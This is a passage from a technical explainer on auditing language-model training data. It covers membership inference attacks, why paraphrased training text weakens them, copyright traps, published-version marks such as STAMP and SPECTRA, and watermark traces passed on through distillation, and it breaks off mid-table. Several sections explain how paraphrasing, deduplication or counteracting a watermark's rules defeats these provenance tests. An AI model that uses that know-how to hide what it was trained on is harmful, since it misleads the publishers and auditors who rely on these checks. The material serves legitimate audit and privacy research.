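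The experts judged that 18 of the 50 documents copied existing work in substance. Half of these matched the method of one or two earlier papers step by step, and the others took a significant part of their method from two or three papers. None credited the originals. The source papers' authors confirmed 12 of the 18 cases, or 24 percent of all the documents. Gupta and Pruthi could not reach the authors for the other six.

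One proposal described a way to measure a language model's uncertainty about its answers. Each part corresponded to part of a 2023 paper, but some terms had changed. For example, the paper's "weighted adjacency matrix" had become a "resonance graph". Such changes remove technical terms that help BM25 find a source. Reviewers in an earlier study had assessed the proposal's novelty without noticing the match.

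The experts in Gupta and Pruthi's study knew they were looking for plagiarism, which may have made them too quick to find it. In four cases, the supposed source papers' authors lowered the similarity score by at least two points on a five-point scale. Authors might also be inclined to recognise their own ideas in another text, so their confirmation is not entirely independent evidence. But the experts had limited time and could have missed other sources.

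Turnitin, a widely used commercial plagiarism checker, did not identify the source of any of the confirmed cases. OpenScholar, an academic search system with a database of 45 million papers, identified the source of one.

Gupta and Pruthi also had GPT-4o deliberately turn 480 papers into plagiarised proposals, each from a single source. Turnitin and OpenScholar failed on all 36 that the researchers gave them. The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o on the full set under three conditions:

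| What the model had to work with | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The proposal and its source | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| The proposal and an academic search engine | 51.3% | 68.5% |
| The proposal alone | 1.3% | 32.7% |

Both models were much better at recognising plagiarism when they were given the source than when they had to find it. GPT-4o did better than the other model without the source, possibly because it had written the proposals. The test contained only plagiarised proposals, so it did not measure how often either model would wrongly flag an original one.

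Turnitin's zero and JLP's 96 percent come from different tasks. JLP searched a fixed collection that contained every source, and its queries were full papers chosen partly for their recoverable clues. A source counted as found if it appeared anywhere in the first 100 results. Turnitin mainly looks for matching text, and the proposals reworded the originals. A search like JLP's might still find the sources Turnitin missed, but it would be harder across the much larger body of published research.

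### The advantage of having both texts

Once the search has found a likely source, an investigator can compare the two texts. If a council article repeats a rival paper's unusual calculation, misspells the same councillor's name and makes the same points in the same order, an editor can show the reporter each match. The reporter can offer another explanation, such as a press release that both papers used.

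An investigator can reasonably accept more false candidates at the search stage than in a final accusation, because a person can check the candidates first. Checking a wrong candidate only takes time, but missing a source may leave the investigator with no evidence at all.

A publisher that suspects an AI company of training on its articles can query the model, but it usually can't see the training documents. So if a membership test gives a positive result, the publisher can't check whether the company used the article, a paraphrase of it or neither.

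## Membership inference on models trained on paraphrased text

A publisher that can't see an AI company's training documents can still use membership inference to test whether the company's model was trained on its articles. These tests generally rely on how well the model predicts the articles' text. Researchers usually call them attacks, because they can also reveal whether someone's medical record was in a training set. Most attacks detect traces of exact wording, so they may work poorly on a model trained on a paraphrase.

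### Three scores for one text

The simplest attack uses the model's loss on a text x, averaged over its n tokens:

loss(x) = −(1/n) Σ ln p(xᵢ | earlier tokens)

A low loss on a text suggests that the model trained on it, but formulaic texts also have a low loss, so other attacks try to correct for how predictable the text is.

Min-K% averages the loss over only the k percent of tokens that are least likely under the model. Most texts contain a few words with low probability under a model, and training on a text tends to raise the probability of even those words. The method fails on unseen texts with very few low-probability words.

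The ratio attack uses a reference model, which ideally did not train on the text:

ratio(x) = suspect model's loss on x / reference model's loss on x

If a text is easy for any model to predict, both losses are low and their ratio hardly changes. A ratio well below that of similar unseen texts suggests that the suspect model trained on the text.

The table shows invented probabilities for the words "raise bus fares by 2 percent" in the council article, treating each word as one token. Min-K% here uses the two least likely of the six tokens.

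| Token or score | Reference model | Model trained on the article | Model trained on a paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| raise | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| bus | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| fares | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| by | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| percent | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Loss | 1.17 | 0.74 | 1.03 |
| Min-K% | 2.30 | 1.41 | 1.93 |
| Ratio | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.88 |

If unseen articles usually have ratios between 0.85 and 1.05, the attack flags the model trained on the article and misses the one trained on the paraphrase. The second model has learned the size of the fare rise but not the phrase, and most of its remaining membership signal comes from the token "2".

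A more compute-intensive attack, LiRA (likelihood ratio attack), requires the auditor to train many models, some with the text and some without it. The auditor then calculates how much more likely the suspect model's score would be if that model had trained on the text than if it had not. This takes hundreds of models, according to JetBrains' *Our Research on Membership Inference Attacks and Preventing Privacy Leaks*.

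### Weak signals from pretraining

During pretraining, the long first stage of training, a model typically processes each text only once among trillions of tokens. One pass leaves little evidence of the text in the model, so membership inference is difficult even without paraphrasing.

Some early studies reported AUCs as high as 0.98. *SOFT* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) cites Duan and colleagues (2024), who attribute such results to a flaw in a popular Wikipedia test set. The texts from the training data were older than the others, so an attack could do well by recognising when a text was written. To check for this problem, researchers now often train a simple classifier on the words in the texts, without access to the model. If the classifier can also separate the training texts from the others, a high AUC for an attack is not good evidence that the model memorised anything.

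Yin, Morris and colleagues (2026) used a harder Wikipedia test in *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction*. The test pairs versions of the same article from before and after a cutoff date, which reduces differences in subject and style. On Qwen2-7B, the AUC was 0.457 for the loss attack and 0.454 for Min-K%, no better than guessing.

Song, Zhang and colleagues tested two attacks on arXiv papers, the loss attack and one that adjusts the loss for how far a file compressor can shrink the text, and got scores of 0.53 to 0.63. Their own method, described in *Optimization and Robustness-Informed Membership Inference Attacks for LLMs*, is more than 90 percent accurate. But it needs the model's weights and a set of texts already known to be in the training data, which a publisher in a dispute would rarely have.

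LiRA can succeed on pretrained language models, according to *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025). The researchers trained both the suspect models and the reference models themselves. A publisher testing a commercial model could hardly train its own reference models, because it would need similar training data and enough computing power to repeat the training many times.

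LiRA's positive results can also be less reliable than they look. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that the share of flagged examples that were true members fell from near-perfect to much lower levels when the models were trained well to avoid overfitting and true members were rare.

Membership inference is easier on fine-tuning data than on pretraining data because the dataset is smaller and the model often processes it several times. Most tests with paraphrased training text use fine-tuned models.

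### Training on the paraphrase and testing with the original

Ertan and colleagues imagine a dispute involving a prosecutor, an accused developer and a judge. The prosecutor has a text and can query the developer's model. The developer may have paraphrased the text before training. The judge can't see the training data and has to decide from the attack's score.

To simulate this, they fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on texts from arXiv, Wikipedia, PubMed, Hacker News and general web pages, with three passes over each dataset. They trained some models on the originals and others on paraphrases, then queried all of them with the originals. Three language models wrote the paraphrases, and the researchers trained a separate model on each version and averaged the results.

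The paraphrasing software kept headings, citations and code unchanged and rewrote the prose. It chose paraphrases that shared few words with the original but scored as similar in meaning. In another version, the researchers also removed the headings and other structure, along with names, numbers and dates.

They fine-tuned the models in two ways. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to them. For an m × n weight matrix, the correction is the product of an m × r matrix and an r × n matrix, so training adjusts r(m + n) numbers instead of mn. With a 4,000 × 4,000 matrix and r = 16, training adjusts 128,000 numbers instead of 16 million. LoRA takes fewer resources, and JetBrains notes that it can also reduce memorisation because the correction has less capacity to store details.

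The table averages results across the five datasets. The columns for all attacks cover eight methods, including the ratio attack. TPR is the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate.

| Training text | LoRA: AUC, all attacks | LoRA: TPR, all attacks | LoRA: TPR, ratio attack | Full: AUC, all attacks | Full: TPR, all attacks | Full: TPR, ratio attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 0.68 | 5% | 17% | 0.96 | 95% | 100% |
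| Paraphrases | 0.58 | 2% | 6% | 0.83 | 32% | 86% |
| Paraphrases without facts or structure | 0.53 | 1% | 2% | 0.68 | 9% | 38% |

With LoRA fine-tuning, paraphrasing removed most of an already weak signal. On arXiv papers, the ratio attack identified 20 percent of the training texts when the model had trained on the originals, 8 percent when it had trained on paraphrases, and 1 percent when the paraphrases also lacked facts and structure.

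Membership inference survived paraphrasing much better under full fine-tuning than under LoRA. Ertan and colleagues acknowledge that AUCs of 0.7 to 0.8 remained, but this understates their results for paraphrasing alone, where the average AUC was 0.79 to 0.86 depending on the dataset. The ratio attack still caught 75% to 97% of the texts at a 1% false positive rate. Their conclusion that membership inference is too brittle to serve as evidence is therefore well supported for LoRA but much less so for full fine-tuning.

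The gap between the last two rows doesn't measure the effect of paraphrase, because deleting a name or a figure changes the content. A separate test under full fine-tuning removed the facts from the originals without rewording them. This lowered the average TPR from 95 to 76 percent, whereas paraphrasing alone lowered it to 32 percent. So the attacks relied more on wording than on isolated facts, though facts that survive a paraphrase do help them.

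The unchanged headings and citations may also have helped. If a developer rewrote them too but kept the facts, the text might leave less evidence than the middle row suggests.

### What a positive result is worth

A positive result multiplies the prior odds that the model trained on a text by the likelihood ratio, which is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate. On PubMed texts under LoRA, at a 1% false positive rate, the attacks had an average true positive rate of 6% when the model had trained on the originals and 2% when it had trained on paraphrases. A positive result therefore multiplies the odds by six for the originals and by two for the paraphrases.

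The next table shows the resulting probabilities for two starting points. In the first, the model trained on one in every 100 articles the publisher checks. In the second, the publisher already has enough evidence to put the chance that the model trained on an article at 50%.

| Attack and training text | Odds multiplied by | Probability after a positive result, starting at 1% | Starting at 50% |
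|---|---|---|---|
| Average attack, LoRA, originals | 6 | 6% | 86% |
| Average attack, LoRA, paraphrases | 2 | 2% | 67% |
| Ratio attack, full fine-tuning, paraphrases | 86 | 46% | 99% |

In the LoRA case, a negative result provides almost no evidence that the model wasn't trained on paraphrases of a text. With a true positive rate (TPR) of 2 percent, the attack fails to flag 98 percent of the texts whose paraphrases were used in training, and it also doesn't flag 99 percent of unrelated texts.

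A publisher with a large archive can get stronger evidence by counting positives across many articles. If it tests 1,000 articles that the developer never used, it should get about 10 positives. If the developer trained on paraphrases of all of them, it should get about 20 at the PubMed rate. If the errors are independent, chance alone would produce 20 or more positives only about 0.3% of the time. They may not be independent, because articles from one newspaper share a style and often repeat the same phrases.

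These calculations also assume that the false positive rate is actually 1 percent. Ertan and colleagues argue that paraphrasing shifts the scores enough to make any fixed threshold unreliable. But their reported detection rates don't test this, because each one uses a threshold set for the model being tested. An auditor could also set a threshold for the suspect model by querying it with similar articles it can't have trained on.

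Such articles are hard to find. Articles published after the model's training ended are a safe choice, but they differ in date, which is the flaw Duan and colleagues identified. Unpublished drafts from the same period would be a better comparison if the publisher kept enough of them.

### The definition and the experiment

The paper defines robustness in a way that its experiment doesn't test. Let A(x; f) be the attack's score for text x on model f, and let T(x) be a paraphrase of x. An attack is robust if, for every such paraphrase,

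|A(x; f) − A(T(x); f)| < ε

for some ε. This compares two texts on one model. The experiment instead compares the score of one text on two models, one trained on x and the other on T(x). To test the definition, the researchers would have had to query the same model with both the original and the paraphrase.

The definition also sets no upper limit on ε. If an attack's scores always lie between 0 and 1, any ε above 1 satisfies the inequality, however badly the attack handles paraphrase. A useful definition would require ε to be small relative to the usual gap in scores between training texts and unseen ones.

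An attack with a very small ε would give nearly the same score to the council article and to a rival's independent report with the same content. That might help a publisher find disguised copies, but would make it harder to tell whose article the developer used.

The auditors in the experiment also queried the models only with the original texts. A publisher that suspects paraphrasing could instead write several paraphrases of its own and combine their scores, which Ertan and colleagues suggest as future work. Some of these might share phrases with the developer's paraphrases, but this is not guaranteed.

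*Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (2025) tested a medical model called Llemr with paraphrased questions and found small but measurable differences in its confidence. According to the paper, paraphrased questions are more realistic than exact ones because an outsider is unlikely to have the exact training text.

### A defence tested on the wrong model

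Zhang and colleagues developed SOFT to protect private data in fine-tuning sets. The method briefly fine-tunes a model, uses its loss to identify the texts most exposed to membership inference, and replaces them with paraphrases. Their results suggested that this reduced the attacks' performance to near random guessing.

Ertan and colleagues found that the published code did not save all of the fine-tuned weights, and that the testing program then loaded the original base model. The attacks therefore ran on a model with no fine-tuning, where their AUC would be near 0.5 whether or not the defence worked. It is unclear how Zhang and colleagues obtained an AUC of about 0.8 for undefended models, because Ertan and colleagues could not reproduce it with this code.

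After correcting the code, Ertan and colleagues found that SOFT weakened the attacks, but less than paraphrasing the whole dataset did. This is plausible because SOFT leaves unselected texts in their original wording.

Another test seems to support the original claim. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) introduces an attack that looks for short memorised stretches instead of averaging over a whole text. SOFT reduced this attack's AUC from 0.837 to about 0.494, and the ratio attack's from 0.703 to about the same level. But an attack would score roughly 0.494 on a model that never trained on the texts, so the result needs confirmation with code that demonstrably loads the fine-tuned model.

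### Attacks that may survive paraphrase better

Ertan and colleagues tested established attacks, and stronger ones now exist. One is EZ-MIA, from *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026). It uses only the positions where the fine-tuned model's top prediction is wrong. At each one, it measures how much the probability of the actual token has risen or fallen relative to the base model. It then divides the sum of the increases by the sum of the decreases.

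This works because fine-tuning can make the right word more likely without making it the model's top prediction. In the invented example, the model trained on the article gives "2" a probability of 0.20, four times the reference model's probability. At a 0.1% false positive rate, EZ-MIA identified 14.0% of training texts, compared with 1.8% for earlier work. A positive result would therefore multiply the odds that a text was in the training data by 140 instead of 18. These figures are for models trained on the original wording, so EZ-MIA may lose much of its advantage after paraphrase.

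Yin and colleagues tested their attack on paraphrased data. The attack gives the suspect model the beginning of a text and has it write several continuations. It then trains the model further, with a higher reward for continuations that share more words and phrases with the true one. The reward also counts matches with the endings of other texts, so that the training doesn't simply teach the model the answer. If the model already has traces of the text in its weights, it should learn to reconstruct the ending more easily.

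The researchers fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on mathematics olympiad problems mixed with other training data. They evaluated the attacks on the original dataset and on a version paraphrased by Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table gives the AUC. The adaptive version of the reconstruction attack also uses a loss-based estimate of how likely it is that each text was in the training data.

| Attack | Original dataset | Paraphrased dataset |
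|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.537 | 0.496 |
| Comparison with a reference model | 0.703 | 0.601 |
| Reconstruction | 0.671 | 0.694 |
| Reconstruction, adaptive version | 0.705 | 0.685 |

The reference-model attack lost about half its advantage over guessing, while the reconstruction attack lost little or nothing. The small rise from 0.671 to 0.694 is probably noise. These figures alone don't show whether the attack would work if a developer trained only on a paraphrase and the auditor had only the original.

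Mathematics may be an unusually favourable case, because a paraphrased problem has to keep its numbers and formulas. News articles and novels give a paraphraser more freedom. The attack also requires the auditor to train the suspect model, which is usually possible only if the developer has released the weights. An auditor can't convert an AUC into odds for a particular document.

### Near-copies and paraphrases leave different traces

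Lightly edited copies pose a different problem from full paraphrases. If two newspapers print the same agency report with a few changes each, and a developer trains on only one version, a membership inference test may still give a positive result for the other.

In *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They took 200 news articles with near-copies elsewhere in the collection and fine-tuned 128 copies of a 2.8-billion-parameter model, randomly including or leaving out each article. They set LiRA's threshold with models that had seen neither the article nor its near-copies.

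Under those conditions, a positive result multiplied the odds of membership by about 62. When the training data contained near-copies of the article but not the article itself, LiRA flagged it 99.7 percent of the time, although the intended false positive rate was 1 percent. A positive result then left the odds unchanged, so it gave no information about whether the model had trained on that exact article.

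The researchers repeated the test with paraphrases that kept the meaning of the original but shared almost no five-token sequences with it. With a simple loss score and an intended false positive rate of 5 percent, 88 percent of the articles missing from the training data tested positive when the model had trained on near-copies of them, compared with 10 percent when it had trained on paraphrases. So when each text appeared only once in training, most of the signal depended on wording.

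Repeated training gave a different result in another experiment, in which Liu and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model several times over on paraphrases of short news items. The loss on the original items then separated models that had seen the paraphrases from models that had not, with an AUC of 0.89. This fits the results of Ertan and colleagues, in which three passes of full fine-tuning left plenty of evidence of membership even after paraphrasing. How often and how intensively a model is trained on a paraphrase therefore seems to matter as much as how thoroughly the text was reworded.

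Removing duplicates from the training data does not stop near-copies from causing false positives. Liu and colleagues used a standard filter to delete texts above a similarity of 0.8, then retrained the model. With only less similar copies remaining, 92 to 99 percent of the articles absent from the training data still tested positive, against an intended false positive rate of 5 percent. EZ-MIA also produced false positives, at a rate of 63 percent, when near-copies were present.

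The result may be false if the publisher claims that the developer used this exact article, but it may be correct if the claim also covers close variants. Liu and colleagues could detect this broader exposure with an AUC of 0.98. They recommend that auditors report only the broader finding unless they can rule out near-copies. That finding still would not show which newspaper's version the developer used, or whether both newspapers had copied the same agency report.

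### Rewriting for quality

Developers can train on paraphrases without wanting to hide anything, as the rephrased web text for the Trinity models and FinePhrase illustrates. WRAP, a 2024 method, rephrases web pages in styles such as encyclopedia text or lists of questions and answers. Nvidia's Nemotron-CC dataset and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 model also use rephrased text.

The experiment by Ertan and colleagues suggests that such rewriting does little harm to quality. They used other language models to grade answers to questions about the training texts from 0 to 100. Under LoRA, models trained on paraphrases averaged 52.8, compared with 49.5 for models trained on the originals and 47.8 for the base model. Ertan and colleagues think varied wording may make a model less likely to learn fixed phrases. But the grades are weak evidence that the models learned the specific content, since training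 on the originals raised the score by only 1.7 points.

Rewriting for quality can produce many differently worded versions of the same page. If a model trains on ten versions of the council article, it sees the bus fare figure ten times but few of the original phrases more than once. The repeated content might leave a detectable trace, as it did in Liu and colleagues' experiment with GPT-2. But they trained a small model for several passes over a small dataset, and the signal could be far weaker when the ten versions are scattered among trillions of other tokens.

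A negative result from a membership test is poor evidence that a developer never used an article, and no evidence that the developer disguised one. Liu and colleagues conclude that when such a test is inconclusive, proof of exact use has to come from records such as the training set itself, signed lists of its contents or access logs. For rephrased text, those records would also have to link each new version to the page it came from, because a search of the training set for the original wording might find nothing.

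## Marks planted in text to show that a model was trained on it

Membership inference needs comparison texts that resemble the suspect text but that the model certainly never trained on. A publisher can make these by preparing several versions of an article before publication, picking one at random to publish and keeping the others secret. If a model later predicts the published version unusually well, a difference in date or topic can't be the reason, because all the versions share both.

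### The rank test

Say the publisher of the council article prepares 100 versions, each with a different random mark, and draws one by lot. Later it measures a suspect model's loss on all 100. If the model trained on none of them, its losses can't depend on the draw, so the published version is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The probability that it has the lowest loss is therefore 1 percent. In general,

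p = rank of the published version / number of versions

This is a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the model never trained on the text. If the publisher accuses the developer only when the published version ranks first, the false positive rate is 1 percent for any model and any article.

The guarantee holds only if the publisher chooses the version at random and the unused versions stay secret. A court would probably want proof that the publisher fixed its choice in advance, such as a dated deposit of all 100 versions.

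With 100 versions of one article, the p-value can't fall below 1 percent, but a publisher can get stronger evidence by using more articles. If it writes two versions of each of 50 articles and tosses a coin to choose which one to publish, a model that trained on none of them will favour the published version in 35 or more pairs only about 0.3 percent of the time.

### Copyright traps

Mapmakers sometimes added a fictitious street to a map so they could recognise copies. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) adapted the idea to training data in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*. A language model generates an odd sequence of words, and the owner of a document inserts it many times into that document.

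The researchers put such traps into books in the training data of CroissantLLM, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on 3 trillion tokens. Documents with traps made up less than 0.04 percent of the training text. For books without traps, two existing membership tests had AUCs of 0.51 and 0.52. For a 100-token trap, the best test had an AUC of 0.748 when the trap was repeated 1,000 times and 0.639 when it was repeated 100 times. For a 25-token trap repeated 1,000 times, the AUC was 0.557.

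Even the best result, an AUC of 0.748, is weak evidence about a single book. It means that in a rank test against 99 unused traps, about 25 would on average score better than the planted one. A thousand copies of a 100-token trap also add 100,000 tokens, slightly more than the length of the average book in the study. Meeus and colleagues suggest that online publishers could spread traps over many articles and hide them from human readers. The test also requires the suspect model's probability for each token, which many commercial services don't reveal.

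### Publishing one of several rewordings

Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi (2025), in *STAMP Your Content*, avoid odd sentences by rewording whole documents. A language model rewrites each document several times, using a green-list watermark with a different key each time. The owner publishes one version and keeps the others private. To test a model, the owner subtracts its average perplexity on the private versions from its perplexity on the published one. (Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a lower value means better prediction.) A paired t-test then combines the differences for all n documents:

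t = mean difference / (standard deviation of the differences / √n)

A large negative t suggests that the model trained on the published versions. The watermarks serve only to vary the wording between versions and do not need to be detected. Without them, the p-values in the main experiment were 18 to about 210 times higher.

In that experiment, the researchers continued training a one-billion-parameter Pythia model on 6.7 billion tokens that included four sets of test questions. Each set appeared once and made up less than 0.001 percent of the text. STAMP's p-values ranged from 0.0007 to 0.000007, while ordinary membership tests on the same questions had AUCs of about 0.5. Like the trap test, STAMP needs token probabilities. It also requires owners to publish a language model's rewording of their text. When researchers reviewed rewordings of their own abstracts, they accepted or preferred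 28 of 40, and wanted minor edits to 11 and major edits to one.

STAMP's false positive rate can be higher than intended. In *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026) applied it to models that had not trained on the marked text, using 1,000 random sets of keys. At an intended rate of 5 percent, the actual rate reached 15.8 percent. A model may by chance assign higher probability to the words that one key favours. If the owner uses that key throughout, this bias recurs across documents, and the t-test counts each recurrence as independent evidence.

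A separate random draw for each document would largely solve this problem, and STAMP allows different keys for different documents. Ranking whole collections would also solve it, but with one published and four private versions, the p-value could not be lower than 0.2.

Shetty, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Perturb Your Data*, propose a related method called SPECTRA. A large model writes ten paraphrases of each document, and a smaller scoring model rates them by their least predictable tokens. The owner publishes a paraphrase that scores close to the original and keeps the original private. To test a suspect model, the owner calculates

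ratio = score of the published version / score of the original

for both the suspect model and the scoring model. The scores are negative, and training on the published version moves its score towards zero, so a lower ratio in the suspect model is evidence of training.

Shetty and colleagues trained a 410-million-parameter Pythia model on 5 billion tokens plus 500 marked documents from each of four sources. SPECTRA's p-values ranged from 3 × 10⁻⁶⁰ to 2 × 10⁻¹², compared with 0.0007 to 0.17 for STAMP. They put each set of documents at less than 0.001 percent of the training text. The true share may have been somewhat higher, because that figure would allow only 100 tokens per document and the documents could be up to 512 tokens long.

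These p-values probably overstate the evidence. On a model that had not trained on the documents, SPECTRA's p-values were 0.003, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.59. A well-calibrated test would produce three such low values out of four less than once in 10,000 attempts. This is probably because two language models can have different ratios even if neither trained on the text, and SPECTRA doesn't rule this out by comparing the published version with versions randomly left unused. Shetty and colleagues' threshold of 0.0001 separated the trained model from the untrained one for all four sources, but four comparisons are too few to establish a false positive rate that low.

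### Watermarks that pass into a model

*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) showed that a model fine-tuned on watermarked text develops a slight preference for the words that the watermark favours, which someone with the key can detect. An AI company can use this effect, called radioactivity, to find out whether a rival trained on its chatbot's output. A publisher can use it by rewording articles with a watermarked model before publication.

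Kirchenbauer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2026), in *Watermarking for Proprietary Dataset Protection*, used a rank test for the publisher's version. They gave the suspect model the marked text and counted how often its top prediction for the next token was on the green list. They repeated the count with a million random keys and calculated the p-value from the true key's rank. The publisher doesn't need to write a million versions of the text, because an unused key changes only the lists. However, the publisher needs the model's prediction at every position and has to know how the model divides text into tokens.

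The trace was much weaker than one might expect from the STAMP and SPECTRA results. In training runs of about 10 billion tokens, a 1.7-billion-parameter model showed no detectable trace of marked documents that it processed once and that made up about 0.005 percent of the text. When the documents were repeated 16 times, they made up about 0.08 percent, and the test clearly identified models trained on them from scratch. The results were less clear for models that had already had other training.

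One of the two keys in these runs also scored high on models that had never trained on marked text. The rank test's false positive rate is calculated over random draws of the key, but a publisher draws only once. If it draws a key like this one, the test may wrongly flag several companies' models. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest first trying keys on representative models and discarding any that score high. For a fair comparison, the unused keys would have to pass the same screening.

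### Deduplication before training

Copyright traps rely on repetition, but developers often remove repeated text. A common filter deletes any sequence of 50 or more tokens that occurs more than once. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, tried to get around this by making each copy of a trap slightly different. They fine-tuned CroissantLLM on books that each contained ten copies of a 100-token trap. The AUC was 0.90 with identical copies and 0.87 with four tokens replaced in each altered copy. Four evenly spaced replacements were enough to avoid the 50-token filter. With 32 tokens replaced, the AUC was 0.68, still above the 0.59 for a single copy.

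STAMP and SPECTRA don't need text to be repeated in the training data, so removing duplicates should do them little harm. The watermark trace is more vulnerable because, in Kirchenbauer and colleagues' runs, it appeared only after several passes. A filter that leaves one copy of each article could remove much of that repeated exposure.

### Paraphrase before training

In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) measured how much an altered copy of a sequence adds to a model's memory of the original, compared with another exact copy. A paraphrase by GPT-4o counted as 0.34 of an exact copy, and one by Llama 3 8B as 0.13. A copy with 15 of its 100 tokens replaced at random counted as 0.43, although the replacements badly damaged its meaning. Paraphrases that kept more four-token sequences from the original contributed more, so the models seem to have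 remembered mostly wording. The original was also in the training data, so these figures don't show how much of it a model would remember after training only on paraphrases.

A trap probably would not survive paraphrase, because a developer's paraphrasing software would likely turn an odd sentence into an ordinary one or leave it out. Meeus and colleagues considered deduplication and filtering but did not report a test with paraphrased traps.

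Rastogi and colleagues and Shetty and colleagues don't report tests on rewritten training text either, and there is good reason to expect their methods to do badly on it. A model trained on a paraphrase of the council article may predict the "2" better in the published version, but it will also predict it better in the private versions, so the comparison cancels the improvement. The test can detect only traces of the published version's particular wording, which a paraphrase removes. Using private versions with the same meaning makes the test fair, but it also hides the model's memory of that meaning, which is the part most likely to survive paraphrase.

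Tests have shown that even lighter edits can make marks much harder to detect. Huang and colleagues altered marked exam questions before fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on them. They compared STAMP and the watermark trace with their own method, which makes randomly chosen pairs of words occur together unusually often. To detect this mark, the auditor needs only the model's output. The auditor has the model write thousands of questions and checks whether the chosen pairs occur together more often than other pairs. The table gives p-values for one set of questions.

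| Mark | Unedited | 30% of words deleted | 30% replaced with synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAMP | 0.007 | 0.065 | 0.030 |
| Watermark trace | 0.000000005 | 0.059 | 0.0008 |
| Word pairs | 0.000005 | 0.007 | 0.002 |

The word-pair mark held up best against deletion, and sentence order doesn't affect it because the two words can be anywhere in a question. But a paraphraser that changes "primarily" to "mainly" breaks every pair that contains "primarily". Huang and colleagues don't claim that the mark survives arbitrary rewriting. The mark also needs a larger share of the data than the designs above. All four models tested had p-values below 0.05 when marked text made up 3.3 percent of the fine-tuning data, but only two did at 0.7 percent.

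A mark in the content of a text is more likely to survive paraphrase. Huang and colleagues mention a 2025 method by Cui and colleagues that inserts plausible but invented facts. A faithful paraphrase has to keep such a fact, and if the owner chose it at random from many equally plausible ones, the owner can still run a rank test against the unused ones. The model's memory of the chosen fact would not cancel out in this comparison, because the other versions contain different facts. However, the owner has to publish something false, which may be acceptable in a novel but hardly in a newspaper.

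### Watermarks in distillation

The most direct evidence on full paraphrase comes from distillation, in which a student model trains on a teacher model's output. In *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) generated 200,000 watermarked question-and-answer pairs with a nine-billion-parameter teacher. They trained students on either the original pairs or paraphrases by DIPPER, then looked for the watermark in the students' output, which requires no access to the students' probabilities. The table gives median p-values for a Llama student with 7 billion parameters. The second column gives the number of preceding tokens that determine which words the watermark favours.

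| Watermark | Preceding tokens | Student tokens per test | Trained on originals | Trained on paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 0 | 3,000 | 3 × 10⁻⁸¹ | 0.00001 |
| Green list | 1 | 30,000 | 8 × 10⁻⁷⁹ | 0.0000001 |
| Green list | 2 | 1 million | 2 × 10⁻²³ | 0.86 |
| SynthID-Text | 0 | 3,000 | 1 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.81 |
| SynthID-Text | 1 | 30,000 | 2 × 10⁻²⁸ | 0.015 |
| SynthID-Text | 2 | 1 million | 0.58 | 1.00 |

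Paraphrase greatly weakened the trace, but the evidence for the two simplest green-list marks was still very strong. An auditor can easily collect 30,000 tokens from a chatbot. The student's training set contained so much watermarked text that even a small surviving bias was detectable. A publisher with a few hundred articles in a huge training set would have much less evidence.

The number of preceding tokens a watermark uses to choose its favoured words matters as much as the paraphrase. When that number was three, neither watermark was detectable in a million tokens of student output, even without paraphrasing. The student has to learn a separate set of favoured words for each combination of preceding tokens, and most combinations occur too rarely for it to do so. The published SynthID-Text experiments used four preceding tokens, so a watermark with that setting would probably not reveal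 distillation in a setup like this one. A company could use fewer tokens, but that would make the watermark easier to forge.

Paraphrasing also made the student less capable. On MT-Bench, which rates answers to open-ended questions out of 10, the Llama model scored 2.64 before distillation and 3.86 to 4.24 after training on the original pairs. After training on paraphrases it scored 2.90 to 3.40, so it kept 16 to 56 percent of the improvement. Multiple-choice scores usually fell less. A developer who paraphrases to hide distillation may therefore lose much of the benefit of training on the teacher's text. The loss may be smaller with paraphrasers newer than DIPPER.

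Methods other than paraphrase also threaten an inherited watermark. Pan and colleagues tested one that estimates the watermark's rules and counteracts them while the student generates text. With this method, no detection test gave a p-value below 0.01, and the student's MT-Bench score fell by less than 5 percent.

### Pooling weak signals over many documents

Owners who planted no marks can still pool evidence across a collection. Dataset inference, as Maini and colleagues developed it for language models in 2024, combines the scores of several membership tests over all the documents and compares them with scores for similar documents that the model never trained on. The test doesn't have to be right about any one document because the claim concerns the whole collection.

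Results without paraphrase vary widely. In Rastogi and colleagues' experiment, dataset inference detected two sets of questions, with p-values of 0.02 and 0.03, but not the other two. Kirchenbauer and colleagues got almost perfect results by pooling simple loss scores. When one owner's documents made up about 0.05 percent of the fine-tuning data, pooled loss identified the models trained on them with an AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.57 for the watermark trace. However, these tests relied on suitable unseen documents or reference models, which a publisher may not have.

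In principle, pooling can make up for much of what paraphrase removes. If training shifts the average score by d standard deviations, and the auditor has n suspect documents and n comparison documents, the expected z-score is

z = d√(n/2)

The AUCs that Ertan and colleagues found under LoRA fine-tuning give a rough estimate of d, if the scores follow a bell curve with equal spread in both groups. The last column shows the number of suspect documents needed for an expected p-value of about 0.001, assuming the documents are independent.

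| Training text | Average AUC | Shift d | Documents needed |
|---|---|---|---|
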